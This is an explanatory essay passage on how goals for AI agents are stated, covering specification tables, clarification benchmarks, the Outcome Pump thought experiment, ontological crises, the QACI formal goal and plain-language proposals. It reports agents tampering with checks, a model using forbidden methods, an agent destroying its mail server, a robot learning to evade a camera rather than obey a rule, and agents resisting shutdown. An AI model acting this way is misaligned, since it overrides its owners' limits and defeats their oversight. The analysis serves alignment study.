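A study of TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, measured the benefit to people. TiCoder has a language model write several versions of a program, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and shows the developer one of the results to accept or reject. For example, suppose a program must find the elements shared by [1,2,2] and [2,2,3]. If the developer rejects [2,2], each element should appear only once, and TiCoder discards the versions that repeat it.

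In a 2024 study, 15 professional developers tried TiCoder on benchmark problems. They judged AI-written code correctly 84 per cent of the time with it and 40 per cent without it. They also found the work less demanding, and could keep the approved examples as tests. The study was small, and its figures measure how well developers recognised correct code, not how often an agent wrote it.

Two benchmarks score clarification separately from coding. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives agents 100 jobs with incomplete requirements and a simulated client to question. One score is the share of jobs that pass every acceptance test, and the other comes from questions about the requirements. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) also scores the agent's plan. Separate scores are useful because they distinguish misunderstandings of the client from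 coding errors, which need different remedies.

Agents still have trouble with whole projects of this kind. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a customer-service agent, giving them a company's records, some existing code and a client who held the requirements. The best, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9 per cent of the simulated conversations, while a reference solution by experts passed 82.2 per cent. The task also involves a lot of programming, so the gap can't be attributed to poor questions alone.

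### What to write down

A written goal for a software agent should cover the end state, the limits, the permitted means and the points at which the agent must stop and ask. For the hotel, it could look like this:

| Part | What the owner writes | A mistake it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| End state | For each guest, room and date, exactly one of the original bookings remains. If any copy is paid, a paid copy remains. | Deleting both of Ana's bookings for room 4, or her booking for room 5 |
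| Limits | Delete no more than five bookings. Don't issue refunds or contact guests. | Emailing Ana that the hotel has cancelled her stay |
| Permitted means | Use the booking system's delete command. Don't edit the database directly or change the program that checks the result. | Passing the check by tampering with it |
| Stop and ask | Ask if two copies are both paid, if two names differ only in spelling, or if the job would exceed five deletions. | Guessing whether "Ana Diaz" and "Anna Diaz" are the same guest |

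The owner should make sure the instruction covers every condition in the check, because otherwise the agent may fail for missing something it had no way to know. The check should also test every requirement in the instruction, or the agent can ignore one and still pass. Trying the check on a few deliberately bad results, such as an empty table and an unchanged one, takes minutes and exposes some of the worst gaps.

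Some limits don't have to depend on how the agent reads its instructions. The owner can give the agent an account that can delete bookings but can't send email or issue refunds, keep the checking program where the agent can't edit it, and copy the bookings table before the agent starts.

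## Formal or plain-language goals for highly capable agents

The hotel owner can limit the damage from a badly stated goal by giving the agent an account that can't send email. But an agent far more capable than its owner might get around this restriction, and its plans might be too complicated for the owner to check.

Researchers who expect highly capable agents disagree about how to state the agents' goals. Some want the goal written entirely in mathematics, because an agent that keeps revising its picture of the world may also change what it thinks ordinary words refer to. Others would use a plain sentence, because an agent that capable would know what people mean. Neither form helps if the agent isn't motivated to pursue the stated goal.

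### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother trapped inside. The person has an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't accept English, so the user identifies the mother with a photograph and makes the device favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which satisfies the request because it moves her away from the centre.

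The user could rule out explosions, but then the mother might fall from a window and break her neck. The device also avoids futures in which the user presses a regret button, so in the story a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button.

This goal is too weak, like the cup goal that seven states with broken cups would satisfy. Yudkowsky argues that no short list of repairs would be enough. The user also cares whether the mother is burned or traumatised, whether she can still see her family and, to a lesser degree, whether the dog survives. Any of these could decide which of two rescues is better. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

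How likely a terrible outcome is depends on how hard the device pushes. An outcome's final probability is proportional to its ordinary probability P₀ multiplied by the chance that the device does not reset time, where r is the chance of a reset:

P(outcome) ∝ P₀(outcome) × (1 − r(outcome))

If the device resets 99 per cent of the time for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. For the fire, suppose that a firefighter would normally carry the mother 50 metres away in one case in a hundred, and that an explosion would throw her 100 metres in one case in a million. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the form of the request matters:

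| Request | Odds of the firefighter against the explosion |
|---|---|
| Accept any distance over 40 metres | 10,000 to 1 |
| Make acceptance ten times as likely for every extra 10 metres | 1 to 10 |

The argument therefore depends on the device strongly favouring high scores on a measure that omits something important. If the device only has to reach a pass mark, the ordinary rescue is far more likely than the explosion. A pass mark gives less protection if the firefighters are an hour away, because the device then has few ordinary rescues to choose from. It also may not protect the user of a planner, since a planner can choose an unusual plan just because it is short.

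Even machines without superhuman intelligence can find solutions nobody expected. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have allowed this solution.

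In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his essay to correct a common misreading. He explained that his point was how much information it takes to describe what a very capable AI would have to want, not that such an AI would fail to understand human values. The story also can't show that a request in English would fail, because the Outcome Pump doesn't understand English.

### When a goal's terms lose their reference

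A predicate such as `cup` refers to something in an agent's model of the world, and a capable agent may replace its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. Suppose an agent must keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal.

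De Blanc wrote the paper at the Singularity Institute, which also recommended Lojban for instructing early general AI. In his example, an agent has to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

To translate the goal, de Blanc looks for a function φ that matches each new location to one or more old ones. If U₀ gives the value of each old location, the value of the new ones is

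U₁ = U₀ ∘ φ

This means that a new location gets the value of the old location it corresponds to, or a weighted average if it corresponds to several. A good φ should let each model predict what happens in the other. The program translates a new location into the old model, makes a move there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction, compares what the agent would see, and adjusts the translations to reduce the total error. The best of ten runs gave this result:

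| New location | Corresponding old location |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal weight |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The old right end corresponds to the new right end, so the agent goes to location 5, as most people would expect.

This translation can give the wrong result for other goals. Suppose the programmer had told the agent to stand at location 3. New location 3 would then have a value of about 0.5 and new location 4 a value of 1, so the agent would go to location 4. That is right if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if they meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions picked out the same place in the old corridor, so comparing the two models can't reveal which one the programmer meant.

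De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world rather than the readings, and an agent could manipulate the readings. For example, a robot whose goal is for its camera to show a tidy cupboard could tape a photograph over the lens.

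After the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein made this problem part of its research agenda. Their example is an agent whose success depends on the amount of diamond in its surroundings. Chemists can define diamond precisely by its atomic structure. But if the agent's model of the world is a computer program that predicts its observations, someone still has to work out which parts of the program represent atoms. This is even harder if the program models quantum physics.

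A household robot could have a small version of the same problem. If a software update replaces named objects with three-dimensional shapes, `in(cup1, cupboard)` has no truth value until somebody links `cup1` to a shape. An engineer can do that, but the problem becomes serious when the agent revises its own model and nobody can read the new one well enough to repair the links.

### Definitions precise enough for a proof

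If a formal goal kept its links to the agent's model, one might be able to prove that the agent's plans aim at it. One approach defines everything as objects in three-dimensional space. This suits cups and cupboards, but honesty, the efficiency of a solar cell and even daytime are hard to describe this way. Daytime may have a statistical definition, because light readings from all over a town rise and fall together, and the word could refer to whatever the readings have in common. It is less clear which measurements could define honesty.

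Another approach is to start with a human-readable model of the world and match its parts to those of the agent's model. There is some reason to think this could work, since translation software can learn to translate between languages without being given matching sentences. But the match would probably have gaps, and one human concept might correspond to several of the agent's. Such a match could support a good guess about what the agent is trying to do, but it wouldn't be enough to prove it.

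A more ambitious idea is a formal language whose words accurately represent human concepts. In an imagined language called Bird, a programmer can write "put a strawberry on a plate" and the agent will do what people normally mean by those words. Lojban's grammar specifies how words fit together, but the meaning of `kabri` ("cup") depends on a dictionary and its readers. Bird would also contain the concept of a cup, including what people do with cups and which objects are borderline cases. Its concept of "in" would exclude a cup balanced on top of a cupboard from being in the cupboard.

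Bird depends on human concepts having an orderly mathematical structure that researchers can discover. Even if they do, the wish argument still applies. "Put a strawberry on a plate" doesn't include "without killing anyone". People can leave that condition out of a contract because laws and customs already cover it, but a machine may not follow either. The solution would be to write "do what I mean" in Bird, but that would require formal definitions of intention and self-reference, which even the imagined version of the language lacks.

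### Orthogonal's formal goal

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a research organisation that tries to write a purely mathematical goal for highly capable agents. In the announcement, *orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, Leake says Orthogonal largely shares MIRI's view of the risks from AI. Orthogonal plans to write a formal goal that would lead to good results if an agent pursued it, and to design an agent that pursues it. The goal should be good enough that an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would act well on it. Orthogonal prefers mathematics because an agent's concepts may change as it learns, while a fully defined formula should keep its value.

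Since a formula for "diamond" or "happiness" would face the problem of reference, Orthogonal's candidate refers to computer files instead. It is called QACI, for "question-answer counterfactual interval". Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, define it in detail, but the main steps are:

1. A person receives a long, distinctive file called the question. Some time later, they save another file, the answer.
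2. The formula covers all the universes that a computation could generate, giving more weight to simpler ones. It looks for the question file in each, using pairs of programs. One program separates the file from the rest of the world, and the other puts a file back.
3. The formula replaces the question with another file of the same length. This could contain the sentence "return a good scoring of actions", padded with zeros.
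4. It follows that altered world forwards and looks for the answer. The answer has to begin with a signature computed from its own contents and the new question.
5. It reads the answer as a mathematical function that gives each possible action a score from 0 to 1.
6. It combines the scores from all the universes and file locations, and the agent chooses an action that it expects to score highly.

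The interval is "counterfactual" because the real person never sees the replacement question, and the formula refers to the answer they would have given if they had. An answer can also include instructions for asking further questions, so the formula can link many intervals and give the imagined person much longer to think.

QACI is built around an English sentence addressed to a person. The mathematics identifies that person's computer and extracts the answer, while the person supplies the understanding of cups, mothers and dogs that a wish leaves out. Orthogonal's goal is therefore formal for the agent, but its quality depends on how the person interprets "good" and how well they can turn their judgment into a function.

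Finding the file may be the hardest technical step. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* states that a method for extracting data from one world would return "garbage" in nearly all others. The hope is that the cases that work will outweigh the noise from those that fail, but this has not been shown.

In the altered world, another powerful AI might also take over the computer and write the answer file itself. To guard against attackers planting copies of a file, Leake and Persson choose the matching states closest in time. The signature shows which question an answer belongs to, but it adds little protection because it uses no secret key. An intruder who had read the question and had enough computing power could also sign an answer.

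The formula covers every possible universe, so nobody could calculate it exactly and the agent would have to estimate the scores. Critics argue that an agent able to estimate them well would already be dangerous. Orthogonal replies that the formula scores actions rather than whole futures, so a weaker agent might be able to do something modest, such as giving written advice. That would need testing, because a poor estimate of a good formula can still lead the agent to a bad action.

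*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a broader objection to formal goals. It argues that human values come from many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different situations, so no single utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) can represent them. This is a good reason not to write such a function by hand, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, because a long program can also apply different rules in different situations. Yudkowsky agrees that values are complex but thinks a finite description of them exists. QACI doesn't require anyone to write that description in advance, but its imagined person still has to score every action.

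QACI remains unfinished. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they were unsure how to combine scores from different universes and only sketched the physics. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists the related posts and is meant to track the state of the research, but it is unclear whether Orthogonal is still developing the idea. The definition also assumes an agent that tries to maximise whatever score it receives, and building that agent is the other half of Orthogonal's plan.

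### The case for plain words

In *Alignment*, Trott proposes giving a very capable language model a goal in ordinary English. The model should do what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while, would have wanted". The goal refers to that person as they were before the AI became superhuman, so changing their mind afterward would not change the goal. This removes one reason for the AI to manipulate them.

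Trott argues that a more capable model would understand the sentence better, and so would know that its creators don't want it to turn everyone into paperclips, or to starve people while obeying every law. He leaves open whether it would resist being switched off, since that depends on what the person would have wanted.

In the cups example, this approach has a clear advantage over a formula, which contains only what somebody put into it. The parent doesn't have to mention brooms, broken cups or noise, because an agent that knows about families can work out that they matter.

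One reply to Trott is that a model trained only to predict text continues a prompt with whatever would probably come next, rather than obeying it. If the prompt is "Notes From a Prompt Factory", the likely continuation is fiction, because no such factory exists. If the prompt asks for the blueprints of a working fusion power plant, the model's blueprints would probably be fictional or wrong, judging by what is on the internet today. A better predictor would imitate such blueprints more accurately.

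Developers can train a model further to follow instructions, but this weakens another part of Trott's argument, that the model won't manipulate its creators for rewards because it has no rewards. Such training often does use rewards, and what the model learns from them may differ from what the instruction means. The proposal therefore needs a way to make the model follow the instruction without teaching it something else.

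There may also be no single answer to what a person "would have wanted". Someone who hears the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, may reach different conclusions. There is no standard way to work out what somebody would want if they were wiser or knew more. Supporters can reply that many answers would still be good, and that a moderate amount of imagined reflection may be enough. This reply is convincing for cups, because almost any version of the parent wants them whole, but less convincing for decisions about the future of society, on which thoughtful people already disagree.

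### Knowing what someone means and caring about it

The best-known reply to the case for plain language is that an agent, like a genie granting a wish, may understand a request perfectly and not care what the person meant. Knowing what people want helps an agent predict their behavior whatever its own goals are, and it could use that knowledge to help or deceive them.

The original version of the reply also relied on timing. Programmers have to build the first version of an agent before it is clever enough to understand "be friendly", so they can't ask the finished agent how to build it. If they give it a faulty goal, its later understanding won't automatically replace that goal.

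Language models have weakened the argument about timing, because they understand ordinary requests long before they are more capable than people at everything, and developers can use that understanding during training. The main argument is still that an agent can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. The agent also needs some mechanism that makes its interpretation of the instruction guide its choice of actions.

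Training can fail to produce this mechanism even if the developer labels every example honestly. Suppose the developer rewards the robot after each nap during which the nursery camera didn't show it in the room. The robot could learn to stay out of the nursery, or it could learn to stay out of the camera's view while inside. Both habits earn the same reward until the developer checks the room by other means. If the developer instead shows the robot videos of other robots obeying the rule, the robot may learn to recognize obedience without learning to obey.

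A classical planner doesn't have this gap, because its goal formula directly determines which plans it accepts and there is no separate motivation to train. This advantage of formal goals comes from the planner's design. In a language model's prompt, `G(asleep → ¬nursery)` is just more text that the model may or may not follow.

Opponents also disagree about what an agent would want by default. Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a very capable agent would tend to acquire them and resist changes to its goal. Penalties for deception might only teach it to avoid what the programmers defined as deception. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that AI doesn't value survival or growth at others' expense, because it lacks the drive of living things to maintain themselves. But Soares and Fallenstein's argument doesn't require such a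 drive, since a robot could resist being switched off just to finish putting the cups away.

### What present agents show

Results from recent models support the claim that capable agents understand plain instructions. Opus 5.5, for example, correctly translated nearly all the mine rover commands in the test by Schön and colleagues. But the test doesn't show what the model would do if following a command conflicted with something its training had rewarded.

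METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol often used forbidden methods suggests that such conflicts matter. It doesn't fully confirm the genie argument, because a model that breaks a rule may have overlooked or misunderstood it. A better test would be to ask the model beforehand whether an action breaks the rule, then give it a chance to take that action. If the model answers correctly and still breaks the rule, it is less likely to have misunderstood.

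*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which an agent destroyed its own mail server to protect a secret that someone other than its owner had entrusted to it. The agent could have asked that person to change their password. According to the paper, it also failed to realise that its owner would no longer be able to use the server.

The agent seems to have taken the request for secrecy too seriously, so the problem wasn't indifference to what people wanted. It misjudged the effects of its action, which a more capable agent might have foreseen. The conflict between the two people is harder to resolve, because "Do what the speaker would have wanted" doesn't settle whether the owner's email matters more than someone else's secret. *Agents of Chaos* leaves open who should decide. One case also can't show how often agents behave like this.

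None of this evidence comes from an agent far more capable than its users in every respect. It shows that a system can have good understanding and still behave unreliably, but it can't show whether training will make behaviour match understanding before agents become too capable to supervise.

### Which faults better wording can repair

The arguments concern different faults, and some of them have nothing to do with the language of the goal:

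| What goes wrong | Example in the house | Where the fault is | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal omits something | The robot puts the cups away noisily | Statement | Add a condition, or use an agent that infers the parent's wishes |
| A term loses its reference | An update removes `cup1` from the robot's model | Link between statement and model | Ground the term again |
| Two people want different things | One parent permits a trip to the nursery and the other forbids it | Statement | Say whose instruction takes priority |
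| The agent misjudges an effect | It unplugs the baby monitor to use the socket | Agent's knowledge | Improve its model and test it |
| The agent has learned the wrong aim | It enters the nursery when the camera is off | Agent's motivation | Change the training, and check what it does when it seems to be unobserved |

In the last case, the parent could write the nursery rule in LTL, Lojban or plain English and get the same result. A locked door would keep out an ordinary household robot, but if an agent could open the lock or persuade somebody to open it, the developer would have to correct what the agent is trying to do.
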